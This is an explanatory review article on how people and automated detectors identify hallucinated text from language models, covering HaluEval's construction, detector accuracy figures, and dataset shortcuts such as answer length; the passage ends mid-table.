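# Can people and automated classifiers tell false text written by language models from true text?

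## What counts as false text, and how detection is scored

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation of the words so far. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. A likely continuation is not always correct, so a model can write fluent but false text. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, give examples such as invented legal precedents and untrue facts in news articles.

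In most detection research, a *hallucination* is a fluent statement by a language model that is false or that the source supplied to the model does not support. People can try to catch hallucinations by reading, or they can use a *detector*, which is any automated method that scores or labels a text as hallucinated or not. The *generator* is the model that wrote the text.

### Factuality and faithfulness

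The definition combines two standards, and a statement can meet one but not the other. A statement meets the standard of *factuality* if it agrees with facts about the world, and *faithfulness* if it is supported by the document, passage or dialogue record that the model received.

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, give a real case of a true but unsupported statement. They had several models write one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, and it never mentioned the year of the election. One model's summary referred to the "2016 London mayoral election". The year is correct, but the model could not have got it from the article. (The same summary called the candidate "Goldwin", which is wrong on both standards.)

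For the opposite case, *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a made-up document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. If a user asks where the Games took place according to the document, "Mars" is supported by the document but false, while "Paris" is true but unfaithful to it. Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues built part of their *FaithEval* test set from documents that, like this one, contradict known facts.

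For the models of 2020, "unsupported" was a fair stand-in for "false". Maynez and colleagues had three annotators check each of 2,500 summaries, a fifth of them written by journalists. More than 70% of the single-sentence summaries contained hallucinations, and over 90% of the additions with no basis in the article were also factually wrong. "Unsupported" is probably a worse stand-in now, because the models pretrained on large bodies of text already had the highest share of true additions in that study.

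Researchers also disagree about whether adding a true statement that is not in the source document is an error. Maynez and colleagues accept the addition if it makes the summary better. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) built *HaluEval*, a test set of false text written on request. They count a summary as hallucinated, even when it is factual, if the document does not imply it. Anyone who accepts such a summary because it is true is marked wrong.

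Bang and colleagues define hallucination differently, measuring it only against the model's input and training data and treating factuality as a separate matter. If a model's training data ended in September 2023 and it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Games, its answer is out of date but, by their definition, not hallucinated. This distinction is more useful to someone repairing the model than to someone reading the answer, which is wrong whichever label applies.

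### What the judge has to go on

Three tasks are common in this research, and each gives the reader or detector different material. The instructions Li and colleagues wrote for testing language models follow the usual form.

In question answering, the judge receives a question and a short answer. One question asks which US highway gives access to Zilpo Road. The correct answer is Highway 60, and the false version is Highway 70. In dialogue, the judge receives the conversation so far and a reply. In one example, a user asks who directed *The Dark Knight*, and the reply names either Christopher Nolan or, falsely, Steven Spielberg. In summarisation, the judge receives a full document and its summary. One article is about an injured chameleon found in a park. The false summary says its owners abandoned it, but the article only quotes an inspector saying they may have released it.

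In this format, the first two tasks mostly test knowledge. The judge can't tell from the text which highway is right, and must know the answer or look it up. Summarisation tests whether the judge can compare a summary with its source. The source contains all the evidence, but it is long, and the error may be a matter of emphasis. Other test sets supply a reference passage with the question, which makes question answering a comparison task too.

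Current models are good at detecting whether a machine wrote a text, which is a separate question from whether the text is true. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) found that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of fully AI-written documents and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. A classifier that detects machine authorship well does not necessarily detect falsehood well. In *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) showed that a style-based classifier could spot a single machine-written sentence in a human article but told false machine-written answers from true ones with only 71% accuracy.

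### How the main detectors work

*Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, October 2026), a meta-study of hallucination detection, sorts existing detectors by the access they need. Some need only the text, so they can be used with any generator, including commercial models whose inner workings are secret. Others need the numbers inside a model.

A *judge model* is a language model that is given a text and asked whether it contains a hallucination. Li and colleagues give the judge descriptions of several kinds of error and some worked examples, and require it to answer "Yes" or "No". The judge needs only the text, plus the source document if the task has one. Some researchers also give it a search engine. Without one, its accuracy on a question like the Zilpo Road example is limited by what it learned about Kentucky highways in training.

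*Entailment models* are usually smaller and do a narrower job. They predict whether one passage implies another, contradicts it or does neither. To check a summary, the researcher pairs the document with each sentence of the summary and flags any sentence that the document does not imply. Maynez and colleagues found that entailment scores correlated better with human judgments of faithfulness than the standard measures of similarity to a reference summary did. The method needs a source text and treats it as true, so it misses errors that the summary repeats from the source, such as "Mars".

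A third approach is to train a classifier on labelled examples. Researchers collect texts that people or other models have labelled as hallucinated or sound, then train a language model to predict these labels for whole texts or individual words. The classifier needs only the text and any source, but training it takes many labels. It learns whatever distinguishes the two groups, which may not be falsehood. Belikova and Rykov observe that with more training, a detector often becomes more accurate on similar data but transfers less well to other models, subjects and definitions of error.

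Consistency methods work from the idea that when a model has learned a fact well, repeated runs of the same question should agree, and when it has not, the answers should scatter. The best-known version is the *semantic entropy* of Farquhar and colleagues. They put one question to the generator ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words. An entailment model then compares the answers, and any two that imply each other go into the same cluster, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one meaning. If p(c) is the probability of cluster c, the semantic entropy is

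SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c),

summed over all clusters. The authors' example is a question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, to which a model sometimes gave the right protein variant and sometimes a near neighbour. Ten answers with one meaning give an entropy of 0. An even split between two meanings gives ln 2, or about 0.69, and ten different meanings give ln 10, about 2.30. A high value marks the question as one where the model is likely to be making things up.

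The full method uses the generator's own probabilities for its answers. A simpler variant, which takes p(c) to be the share of the ten answers that fall in each cluster, performed about as well. Both require running the generator again, so the finished text alone is not enough. Farquhar and colleagues state that the method misses common misconceptions the model has learned, because the model will repeat them in all ten answers and the entropy will be 0. The basic score also applies to the question rather than to any one answer, so it cannot identify a false answer that somebody told a model to write.

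*Probes* look inside a model. As a model processes text, it represents each word-piece, or token, as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that reads those numbers. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, used one of the simplest kinds. It computes

p = σ(w·h + b),

where h is the hidden state at a layer near the end of the model, w and b are weights learned from labelled examples, and σ squeezes the result to a value between 0 and 1. The output is a running estimate, token by token, of whether the model is in the middle of an invented name, date or citation. This costs almost nothing to run but requires a model whose weights are open. That model need not be the generator, since probes trained on one model also worked on text from others. Probes share the weakness of trained classifiers,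 though. When Farquhar and colleagues trained a similar classifier on one set of questions and applied it to another, its performance dropped.

### Accuracy, misses, false alarms and AUROC

Suppose a detector judges 100 texts, 40 of which contain a hallucination.

| | Flagged as false | Accepted as true | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False texts | 30 | 10 (misses) | 40 |
| True texts | 6 (false alarms) | 54 | 60 |

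*Accuracy* is the share of correct verdicts. The detector flagged 30 false texts and accepted 54 true ones, so it was right on 84 of 100 texts, or 84%. A *miss* is a false text accepted as true. The detector missed 10 of 40 false texts, a miss rate of 25%. A *false alarm* is a true text flagged as false. The detector flagged 6 of 60 true texts, a false alarm rate of 10%.

Accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the texts are false. A detector that accepted every text as true would score 60% on this set. If only 5 of the 100 texts were false, it would score 95% and still catch none of them. Li and colleagues test a judge on either the correct or the false version of each item, chosen at random, so guessing would score 50% in their results.

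The mix of true and false items also affects how likely a flag is to be correct. Obeso and colleagues tested the judge model that produced their labels, Claude 4 Sonnet with web search, by planting 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages. It caught 729 of them, missing 19%, and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the names, dates and other items left unchanged. At the same rates, in a text with 1,000 such items, 50 of them wrong, the judge would flag about 40 of the wrong items and about 150 of the right ones, so roughly four flags in five would be mistaken.

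Many detectors give each text a score, and the user chooses a threshold above which to flag the text as false. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen false text above a randomly chosen true one. The 40 false and 60 true texts in the table form 2,400 such pairs, so an AUROC of 0.9 would mean that the detector ranks 2,160 of them correctly. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Unlike accuracy, AUROC does not change merely because false texts become rarer. It does not show how many misses and false alarms a user will get at the chosen threshold.

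A detection method's AUROC can vary with the test, as results for semantic entropy show. Farquhar and colleagues report an average of 0.79 over 30 combinations of models and question sets, all with sentence-length answers. Obeso and colleagues adapted the method to long answers from Llama-3.3-70B and measured 0.71, compared with 0.87 for their simple probe and 0.90 for a version that also fine-tuned parts of the model. The two results for semantic entropy don't conflict, because the groups tested different texts and used different units of error.

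### Where the false texts come from

Belikova and Rykov argue in their meta-study that a detector's score describes the detector and the test set together. They write the score as S(d; B), the average mark that detector d earns on texts from test set B. They say two scores are directly comparable only if the test sets are similar enough in what counts as an error, the unit being judged (a whole response, a claim or a few words), the labels and metric, and the kind of text.

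The last of these depends largely on the errors' provenance, or how they arose. *Natural* test data are ordinary model outputs that annotators check afterwards. They come closest to what users meet, but researchers don't control the rate or type of error, which vary with the model and the task. *Semi-natural* data contain real model errors made under conditions arranged to provoke them. To build one such set, PsiloQA, researchers asked a model questions without giving it the passages it needed to answer them. Farquhar and colleagues similarly dropped the reference passages from their question sets, because models made too few mistakes to study when they had the passages. Semi-natural data over-represent whatever type of failure the conditions provoke.

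*Synthetic* data contain deliberate errors, made by editing true text or by instructing a model to write something false. HaluEval is one example. Researchers can choose the types of error and balance them exactly, but the procedure may leave its own traces, which a detector can pick up. An *induced hallucination* is false text that a model wrote on instruction. A *natural hallucination* is an error that a model made while trying to do its task, even if the researcher made the task harder than usual.

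The experiment in the meta-study concerns only the choice of metric. Belikova and Rykov took 154 English model outputs in which several annotators had marked the false words, treated one annotator's marks as a detector's output, and scored them against the majority of the others. On a scale from 0 to 1, the marks scored 0.29 when only exactly matching boundaries counted and 0.65 when partial overlap received credit. They also argue that provenance matters, because detectors that do well on synthetic errors do not necessarily do well on natural ones, but they did not measure this. Finding the size and direction of any gap would require testing detectors on both kinds of error.

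## HaluEval, a test set of false text written on request

Much of the research comparing detection across question answering, dialogue and summarisation builds on one experiment by Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023). They had ChatGPT write 30,000 false texts, 10,000 for each task, and then asked ChatGPT and other language models to tell them from the true versions. They first called the test set HELMA, and published the final version of the paper in December 2023 as *HaluEval*. The set also includes 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT replies that people checked, but the comparison between tasks does not use them.

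### How ChatGPT wrote the false texts

Li and colleagues drew 10,000 items at random from each of three existing datasets. The questions came from HotpotQA, where an answer usually requires combining two facts. The conversations came from OpenDialKG, whose replies draw on a database of linked facts, and the news articles and summaries came from the CNN/Daily Mail collection. The correct answer, reply or summary already in each item served as the true version, and ChatGPT wrote a false counterpart.

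The instruction given to ChatGPT had three parts: its role and goal, a list of error patterns, and worked examples of each pattern. The Zilpo Road question is one of the worked examples. According to its background passage, drivers reach the byway from US Highway 60 near Morehead, Kentucky, and Morehead lies on both US 60 (the historic Midland Trail) and Interstate 64. The example then gives the question (which highway gives access to Zilpo Road and is also called the Midland Trail?), the right answer, "U.S. Highway 60", and a false answer to imitate, "U.S. Highway 70". After the examples, ChatGPT receives a new passage, question and right answer, and has to write a false answer.

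ChatGPT had the right answer when it wrote the false text. It was also instructed to make the false answer no more than about five words longer than the right one. When the right answer has only two or three words, the false one can still be much longer, and its length can reveal that it is false.

The error patterns differ by task. Li and colleagues took them from earlier studies of model errors, and they report how many false texts of each kind the set contains.

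| Task | What the pattern asks for | False texts |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | Misunderstand the question | 2,280 |
| | Contradict the facts or invent some | 1,378 |
| | Answer too generally or too specifically | 5,102 |
| | Reason wrongly from the facts | 1,240 |
| Dialogue | Swap a name or thing for a very similar one | 8,330 |
| | Swap it for a dissimilar one | 1,196 |
| | Swap it for one of a different type | 474 |
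| Summarisation | Add true information that the document does not imply | 2,614 |
| | Add false or invented information | 3,562 |
| | Contradict the document | 3,824 |

The instruction for each task listed all the error patterns and let ChatGPT choose among them, which produced very uneven proportions. In the dialogue task, five in six false replies replace one name with a similar one, such as Christopher Nolan with Steven Spielberg. In question answering, about half of the false answers have the wrong level of detail, and an answer that is only too general may still be true. A difference in scores between two tasks could therefore come from the kind of error rather than from the task.

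Li and colleagues had ChatGPT write two false candidates for every item, and they gave it the instruction in two ways. In *one-pass generation*, they sent the whole instruction in one message. In *conversational generation*, they sent the instruction in parts over several messages, checked that ChatGPT could follow each part, and then asked for a false text. They expected the two methods to produce different kinds of mistakes.

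"Conversational" describes how the researchers instructed the generator, not the dialogue task. All three tasks used both conversational and one-pass generation, so even a false news summary can come from the conversational method.

The last step, *filtering*, kept one of the two candidates. Li and colleagues told ChatGPT to act as a judge and pick the better and more correct answer. In the worked example, again about Zilpo Road, the choice is between Highway 60 and Highway 70, and the judge picks Highway 60, the correct answer. In the real items, however, both candidates were false, and the researchers expected ChatGPT to pick the one that looked more like a correct answer. For example, if one-pass generation had produced "U.S. Highway 70" and conversational generation "the Pacific Coast Highway", a good filter would keep Highway 70, because the Pacific Coast Highway is on the other side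 of the country and easier to rule out.

One finished item is a question about the political party of the man who opened the Royal Spa Centre in 1972. The true answer is "Conservative" and the false one is "Labour Party".

### Accuracy on the three tasks

The judge model received either the true or the false version of each item. For question answering, it did not receive the background passage that the generator had used. Li and colleagues set the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, to 1.0 for writing the false texts and to 0 for judging.

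In this experiment, ChatGPT is GPT-3.5-turbo. The other models in the table are older OpenAI models: GPT-3 and two successors that OpenAI trained further to follow instructions.

| Judge model | Question answering | Dialogue | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (davinci) | 49.21% | 50.02% | 51.23% |
| text-davinci-002 | 60.05% | 60.81% | 47.77% |
| text-davinci-003 | 49.65% | 68.37% | 48.07% |
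| ChatGPT | 62.59% | 72.40% | 58.53% |

ChatGPT did best on dialogue and worst on summaries, even though it could check each summary against the article. GPT-3 was at chance (50%) throughout.

With 10,000 items per task, the standard error of each score is about half a percentage point, so the two text-davinci models scored about four standard errors below chance on summaries. Li and colleagues conclude from the table that training a model to follow instructions, and then on human feedback, makes it better at recognising hallucinations. The dialogue scores fit this conclusion, but text-davinci-003 scored ten points below text-davinci-002 on question answering.

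The tasks' order of difficulty also depends on which model is judging. The question and dialogue tasks were equally hard for text-davinci-002, but almost 19 points apart for text-davinci-003. Scores have since risen. *Geometry-Aware Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports 83.5 on the dialogue task for Qwen3-32B, a newer open model, when it is given carefully chosen worked examples.

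### Misses and false alarms behind the scores

Li and colleagues do not report how ChatGPT's errors divide into misses and false alarms, but the rate of each can be estimated from two of their tables. One table gives accuracy, and the other counts the false texts that ChatGPT failed to recognise: 3,109 in question answering, 891 in dialogue and 3,868 in summarisation.

The estimate assumes 10,000 test items per task and that half of them were false, since the researchers chose the version at random. In question answering, an accuracy of 62.59% means 3,741 wrong verdicts. Of these, 3,109 were misses, which leaves 632 false alarms. Dividing each by 5,000 gives a miss rate of 62% and a false alarm rate of 13%. The same steps give the other two rows.

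| Task | Accuracy | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Share of all texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 62.59% | 62% | 13% | 25% |
| Dialogue | 72.40% | 18% | 37% | 60% |
| Summarisation | 58.53% | 77% | 6% | 14% |

A random draw would rarely give exactly 5,000 false texts, but the likely deviation changes these rates by only about a percentage point.

ChatGPT was somewhat more accurate on dialogue than on the other tasks, but its errors differed more from task to task than its accuracy did. It accepted nearly all the summaries, including more than three quarters of the false ones, and almost never flagged a true one. In dialogue, it flagged most replies, including more than a third of the true ones. Someone using ChatGPT to screen text would therefore have had a problem with undetected errors in summaries and with false alarms in chat replies.

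Some of the gap in accuracy comes from this difference in readiness to answer "Yes". Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, offers a rough way to separate readiness from the ability to tell true from false. It assumes that the judge has a level of suspicion about each text, that suspicion follows a bell curve for true texts and another of equal width for false texts, and that the judge flags everything above some threshold. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is

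d′ = z(share of false texts flagged) − z(share of true texts flagged),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For question answering this is z(0.378) − z(0.126), or −0.31 + 1.14 = 0.83. Dialogue comes to 1.24 and summarisation to 0.84. With a threshold halfway between the curves, these distances would give accuracies of about 66%, 73% and 66%.

On this estimate, ChatGPT was no worse at summaries than at questions, and the four-point gap in the published scores comes from a more lenient threshold for summaries. Dialogue still leads by about seven points. The bell-curve assumption may be wrong and can't be tested with a single pair of rates per task, but the example illustrates how much a ranking of tasks by accuracy can depend on the judge's threshold.

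GPT-3.5-turbo does not always lean toward calling dialogue replies false. *HalluDial* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested it on a different set of replies, with different instructions and a mixture of induced and natural errors. Its accuracy was 73.60%, close to its HaluEval figure. Its average recall, the mean of the share of false replies it flagged and the share of true replies it accepted, was 67.87%. If 40% of the test replies were false, as in the whole of HalluDial, these two figures imply that it missed about 60% of the false replies and wrongly flagged about 4% of the true ones, the opposite of its tendency on HaluEval.

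### Which errors ChatGPT missed

Li and colleagues also break the misses down by error pattern. In question answering, half of the missed answers were based on a misunderstanding of the question. In dialogue, just over half of the misses replaced a name with a similar one. In summarisation, 3,106 of the 3,868 misses (80%) were summaries containing true information that the article did not imply. Li and colleagues infer that models lack the relevant knowledge, or fail to connect it, when they judge such summaries.

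These counts can't all be correct. The set contains only 2,614 true-but-unsupported summaries, so ChatGPT can't have missed 3,106 of them. In question answering, the paper lists 1,027 missed answers with faulty reasoning, but the set has 1,240 such answers, and a random draw would have put only about 620 of them in the test. The pattern labels in one of the two tables are probably wrong or in a different order, so miss rates by pattern can't be calculated.

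If the counts of generated summaries are right, ChatGPT was poor at finding inventions and contradictions in summaries, not just additions that were true but unsupported. Accepting a true addition is arguably not a mistake, and such cases could explain part of the 77% miss rate. About 1,307 of the 2,614 true-but-unsupported summaries should have appeared in the test. Even if ChatGPT had missed every one of them, it would still have missed 2,561 of the other 3,693 false summaries, or 69%.

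### Supplying facts, reasoning steps and a comparison

Li and colleagues tried three ways of helping ChatGPT identify false text. They gave it relevant facts from Wikipedia, asked it to write out its reasoning before its verdict (chain-of-thought prompting), or showed it the true version beside the false one and asked which was which.

| Condition | Question answering | Dialogue | Summarisation |
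|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT alone | 62.59% | 72.40% | 58.53% |
| With supplied facts | 76.83% | 73.80% | not tested |
| With reasoning steps | 59.58% | 71.39% | 61.21% |
| With both versions side by side | 49.19% | 68.67% | 49.46% |

Giving the judge facts helped most in question answering, by 14 points, as one would expect if the task mainly tests knowledge. The judge still got almost a quarter of the items wrong. The researchers did not give it facts for summaries because the article already contains the evidence.

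The gain in dialogue was only 1.4 points. Li and colleagues suggest that outside knowledge does not easily expose swapped names. Their own example seems to contradict this, because a judge given a passage naming Christopher Nolan as the director of *The Dark Knight* could use it to reject Spielberg. The estimated error rates suggest another explanation. Roughly two thirds of ChatGPT's errors in dialogue were false alarms, so there were few misses for the facts to correct. A much larger gain would have required ChatGPT to use the facts to accept more true replies. This is a guess, because the paper does not give misses and false alarms for the condition with facts.

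Adding reasoning steps lowered accuracy by three points in question answering and raised it by almost three in summarisation. Accuracy in dialogue fell by one point, which is too small a change to distinguish from chance. This pattern is plausible because reasoning can help a judge compare a summary with the article, but it can't supply a fact the judge doesn't know, such as a detail about a highway in Kentucky.

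The strangest result is that ChatGPT fell to chance on questions and summaries when it saw the true and false versions side by side. Seeing both should make the task easier, because the judge can focus on where they differ and knows that exactly one is right. Li and colleagues think the false texts resemble the true ones so closely that the comparison confused the model. Filtering may also have contributed, since ChatGPT had already picked each false text as the better of two false candidates.

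### What filtering should do to detection

Filtering ought to make false text harder to catch, and a small calculation indicates by how much. Suppose a detector recognises any single false candidate with probability 0.6, and that its success on one candidate is independent of its success on the other. A perfect filter keeps a candidate that the detector would miss whenever there is one. The surviving text is then recognisable only if the detector would have caught both candidates, which has probability

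0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

Detection falls from 60% to 36%, although neither generation method has become better at producing convincing falsehoods. With three candidates, it would fall to 0.6³, or about 22%.

A real filter sometimes picks the wrong candidate. Let p be the chance of recognising a single candidate, and let q be the chance that the filter keeps the harder one when the detector would catch one and miss the other. The chance of recognising the surviving text is

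p² + 2p(1 − p)(1 − q).

With p = 0.6, a perfect filter (q = 1) gives 0.36, a filter that is right three times in four (q = 0.75) gives 0.48, and a coin toss (q = 0.5) gives 0.60, the same as p.

The independence of the two candidates matters as much as the filter's skill. If one-pass and conversational generation both produce "U.S. Highway 70", filtering makes no difference. If the detector's successes on the two candidates have a correlation of r, a perfect filter leaves the detector with a success rate of 0.36 + 0.24r, which is 0.48 when r is 0.5.

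Correlation of this kind is likely. For *MedHallu*, a test set of false answers to medical questions, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a model write 50 false answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning. Answers in the same group tended to either all fool the detecting models or all fail to. Filtering would therefore achieve little when two candidates make the same mistake in different words.

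It is also unclear how well ChatGPT filtered the texts. The side-by-side test is the closest available measurement, because it also required ChatGPT to choose the more correct of two texts, and on questions and summaries ChatGPT did no better than chance. But ChatGPT had the background passage when filtering, and the side-by-side test used false texts that had already survived the filter, so the true value of q could be well above one half.

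Li and colleagues do not score one-pass, conversational and filtered texts separately in their main tables or appendix, and no later study appears to have done so. It is therefore unknown whether conversational generation produces more convincing falsehoods than one-pass generation, or what effect filtering had in HaluEval.

Pandit and colleagues provide the closest evidence on filtering. They had three language models each compare a false medical answer with the true one and pick the more accurate one. They called a false answer "hard" if it fooled all three models, "medium" if it fooled two, and "easy" if it fooled one. When repeated attempts fooled none, they kept the candidate most similar to the true answer and called it easy. They then tested a range of judge models without giving them the background text, and scored them with F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with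 the share of false texts caught. A perfect detector scores 1.

| Judge model | Part in the filtering | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | none | 0.844 | 0.758 | 0.625 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 0.679 | 0.515 | 0.372 |
| GPT-4o mini | filter | 0.783 | 0.603 | 0.446 |
| Gemma-2-9B | filter | 0.693 | 0.512 | 0.347 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | filter | 0.733 | 0.528 | 0.402 |

The result is partly circular for the three models that did the filtering, because the hard answers are by definition the ones they had misclassified as true. Their scores fell by 0.33 to 0.35 from easy to hard answers. But the score of Llama-3.1-8B, which had no part in the filtering, fell by 0.31, and GPT-4o's fell by 0.22. Much of what makes an answer hard for one model to detect evidently makes it hard for others. The hard answers were also slightly closer to the truth in meaning, with an average similarity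 of 0.715 for answers the detecting models misclassified and 0.696 for those they classified correctly.

This supports the idea that selecting for plausibility makes false text harder to detect. It doesn't show how large the effect is for HaluEval, for two reasons. Pandit and colleagues had no unfiltered set for comparison, and their filter compared each candidate with the truth, whereas in HaluEval ChatGPT compared two false candidates with each other.

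Xie, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection*, followed HaluEval's design more closely. Their generator wrote three false replies for each dialogue item and error pattern, and a judge model kept the one it scored highest for being both false and plausible. They varied the instructions but always kept this selection step, so their results show the effect of the instructions, not of the selection. When they removed the descriptions of specific error patterns, the average F1 of trained detectors rose from 0.908 to 0.973. Removing the guidance on matching the style of true replies raised it only to 0.917. Instructions about which errors to make can therefore clearly affect how well detectors perform.

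The same study casts some doubt on Li and colleagues' explanation that their false texts are hard to detect because they closely resemble true ones. Xie and colleagues measured the distance between false and true replies in three ways. On OpenDialKG, the dataset behind HaluEval's dialogue task, the average distance was 0.362 for HaluEval's method and 0.256 for their own. False texts can evidently be a good deal closer to true ones than those HaluEval's method produces.

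### One model in three roles

ChatGPT wrote the false texts, filtered them and then served as the main judge. If the filtering worked, it removed the candidates that ChatGPT found implausible, which should have lowered ChatGPT's score more than that of a model with different weaknesses. ChatGPT still outscored the three older models on every task, but it was also the strongest of the four and might have led by more on texts that another model had written and filtered. The medical results suggest that this handicap exists but is modest, since the filtering models' scores fell only slightly more than Llama-3.1-8B's.

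Using a single generator also limits how far HaluEval's scores apply to false text in general. Xie and colleagues had six models write false replies and trained detectors on each model's output. The detectors averaged an F1 of 0.938 on new replies from the same generator and 0.846 on replies from the other five. HaluEval can't show such a difference, because all 30,000 of its false texts come from one version of ChatGPT. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2023) argue in *AutoHall* that collections of model errors also go out of date, since a newer model may no longer make an older one's mistakes. The successor, HaluEval 2.0, instead measures the rate of false statements in a model's own answers to 8,770 questions in five subject areas, according to Bang and colleagues.

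## Shortcuts and wrong labels in the test sets

In HaluEval, ChatGPT wrote every false text, while every true text came from a dataset that people had written. The true and false texts can therefore differ in length and style, and a detector can score well by using those differences as a shortcut. In other test sets, some of the labels are wrong. Several audits since 2023 have measured how much shortcuts and wrong labels distort detection scores.

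### Answer length in HaluEval

Friel and Sanyal (2023), in *ChainPoll*, reviewed existing test sets while developing a commercial detector. They found that false answers in HaluEval's question-answering task averaged 66 characters and true ones 14. About 90% of the true answers had fewer than 25 characters, compared with 5% of the false ones.

Suppose a rule flags every answer of 25 characters or more. It catches 95% of the false answers and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones. With equal numbers of each, its accuracy is

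(0.95 + 0.90) / 2 = 92.5%.

The length rule uses neither the question nor the meaning of the answer. ChatGPT could use both and was right 62.59% of the time, or 76.83% when it was also given relevant facts from Wikipedia. False texts also tend to be longer in the other two tasks, but by a smaller margin. The best length rules for those tasks are right on somewhere between 67% and 83% of the texts, while ChatGPT was right on 58.53% of the summaries.

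Some items do not have this flaw. The true and false answers to the Royal Spa Centre question, "Conservative" and "Labour Party", have 12 characters each. But an average difference of 52 characters is eight or nine English words, so ChatGPT must often have added more than the limit of about five words in its instructions.

Friel and Sanyal left HaluEval out of their tests because success on it would not carry over to natural errors. They mistakenly describe its true answers as ordinary ChatGPT output, when those answers came from HotpotQA. The problem is therefore worse than they describe, because ChatGPT wrote all of the false answers and none of the true ones, so a detector of machine authorship would get a high score.

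### A classifier that never saw the question

Quevedo, Rivas and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Model Generation*, came across a similar giveaway by accident. They ran each HaluEval text through a second language model and recorded how probable that model found each token. They then reduced these probabilities to four numbers:

- the lowest probability of any token in the text
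- the average probability of the tokens
- the largest gap between the second model's preferred token and the token actually in the text
- the smallest gap, at any position, between the most and least likely tokens in the vocabulary.

They trained a small neural network on these numbers for 10% of the texts and tested it on the other 90%. They repeated the test without the context (the question, conversation or article that came with each text). The table gives the accuracy with two of the models that supplied the probabilities, the older open models BART and GPT-J.

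| Task | BART, with context | BART, text alone | GPT-J, with context | GPT-J, text alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 95% | 96% | 77% | 73% |
| Dialogue | 66% | 65% | 66% | 67% |
| Summarisation | 77% | 99% | 98% | 99% |

Nobody can tell whether "Conservative" is the right answer without knowing the question, or whether a summary is faithful without the article, so the scores of 96% and 99% can't come from detecting falsehood. Quevedo and colleagues checked that they had not accidentally trained on test data, and concluded that the way Li and colleagues generated the texts probably left a statistical pattern in them.

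The pattern may simply reflect whether a person or a model wrote the text. Machine-written text tends to be more predictable to language models than human writing, and one of the four numbers alone was enough to reach 98% on summaries with GPT-J. The researchers did not test this explanation.

The method gave different results on other data. Removing the context lowered the scores, as it should, on a set of Wikipedia continuations by several models in which annotators had marked the errors. The classifier did worse than an existing baseline on short true and false statements about topics such as cities and animals. Quevedo and colleagues still consider HaluEval useful for testing detectors that were not trained on its labelled examples.

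### Why judge models missed the giveaway

ChatGPT did badly on texts that a length rule can almost sort into true and false. It was judging from a prompt that did not mention length, and being long is not a reason to call an answer false. A trained classifier, by contrast, gets labels for about 2,000 texts per task and adjusts to whatever separates the two groups, including length.

ChatGPT made little use of length in the side-by-side test. In the question-answering pairs, at most 10% of the true answers have 25 or more characters and at most 5% of the false ones have fewer, so at least 85% of the pairs combine a true answer under 25 characters with a false one of 25 or more. Always calling the longer answer false would therefore be right at least 85% of the time, while ChatGPT scored 49.19%.

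A judge model can also learn a giveaway from enough labelled examples. Qwen3-32B had carefully chosen examples for the dialogue task, so some of its advantage over ChatGPT could come from recognising style. Testing it without the conversation would help show whether it does.

### Shortcuts in test sets of natural errors

Test sets built from natural errors don't need a separate author for the false texts, but they can contain other shortcuts. Friel and Sanyal found one in SummEval, a collection of news summaries by 24 older models with human ratings of consistency. GPTScore, a published detector, scores a summary by the probability a language model assigns to it after an instruction to write a factually consistent summary. These scores had a rank correlation of 0.460 with the human ratings. The correlation was 0.458 without the instruction, when the score measured only how predictable the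 summary was.

A few very weak models had written many of the inconsistent summaries, and their text was nearly incoherent, so GPTScore was detecting these summaries by their bad writing. Friel and Sanyal also tested it on four datasets they chose themselves, in which ChatGPT wrote most of the answers. Its average AUROC there was 0.524, close to chance.

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found another shortcut in RAGTruth, a set of model responses with human labels. RAGTruth has three tasks, which are answering questions from passages, summarising, and turning structured data into prose, and the rate of hallucination differs between them. In the test portion for Llama-2-7B, 82% of the data-to-text responses contained hallucinations, compared with about 35% of the answers and 34% of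 the summaries.

The researchers tried a rule that flags every data-to-text response as false and accepts all others. With equal numbers of responses from each task, the rule catches 54% of the false responses and accepts 88% of the true ones. For a yes-or-no rule, AUROC is the average of these two shares, or 0.71. ReDeEP, a leading detector, scored 0.73 to 0.75. It combines measurements from inside the model of how much the model draws on the supplied passage and how much on its stored knowledge.

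Pooling the tasks hid how weak ReDeEP was on each one. The version that scored 0.73 overall scored 0.64 on question answering, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on data-to-text, which is below chance. A detector can reach the pooled score by giving data-to-text responses higher scores as a group. A simple probe identified the task from the model's hidden states with an AUROC of 1.0, so the group is easy to recognise.

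Dubanowska and colleagues then took detectors trained or tuned on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. SAPLMA, one of the detectors in the table, is a small neural network that takes a language model's hidden states as input.

| Detector | AUROC on RAGTruth | AUROC on SQuAD |
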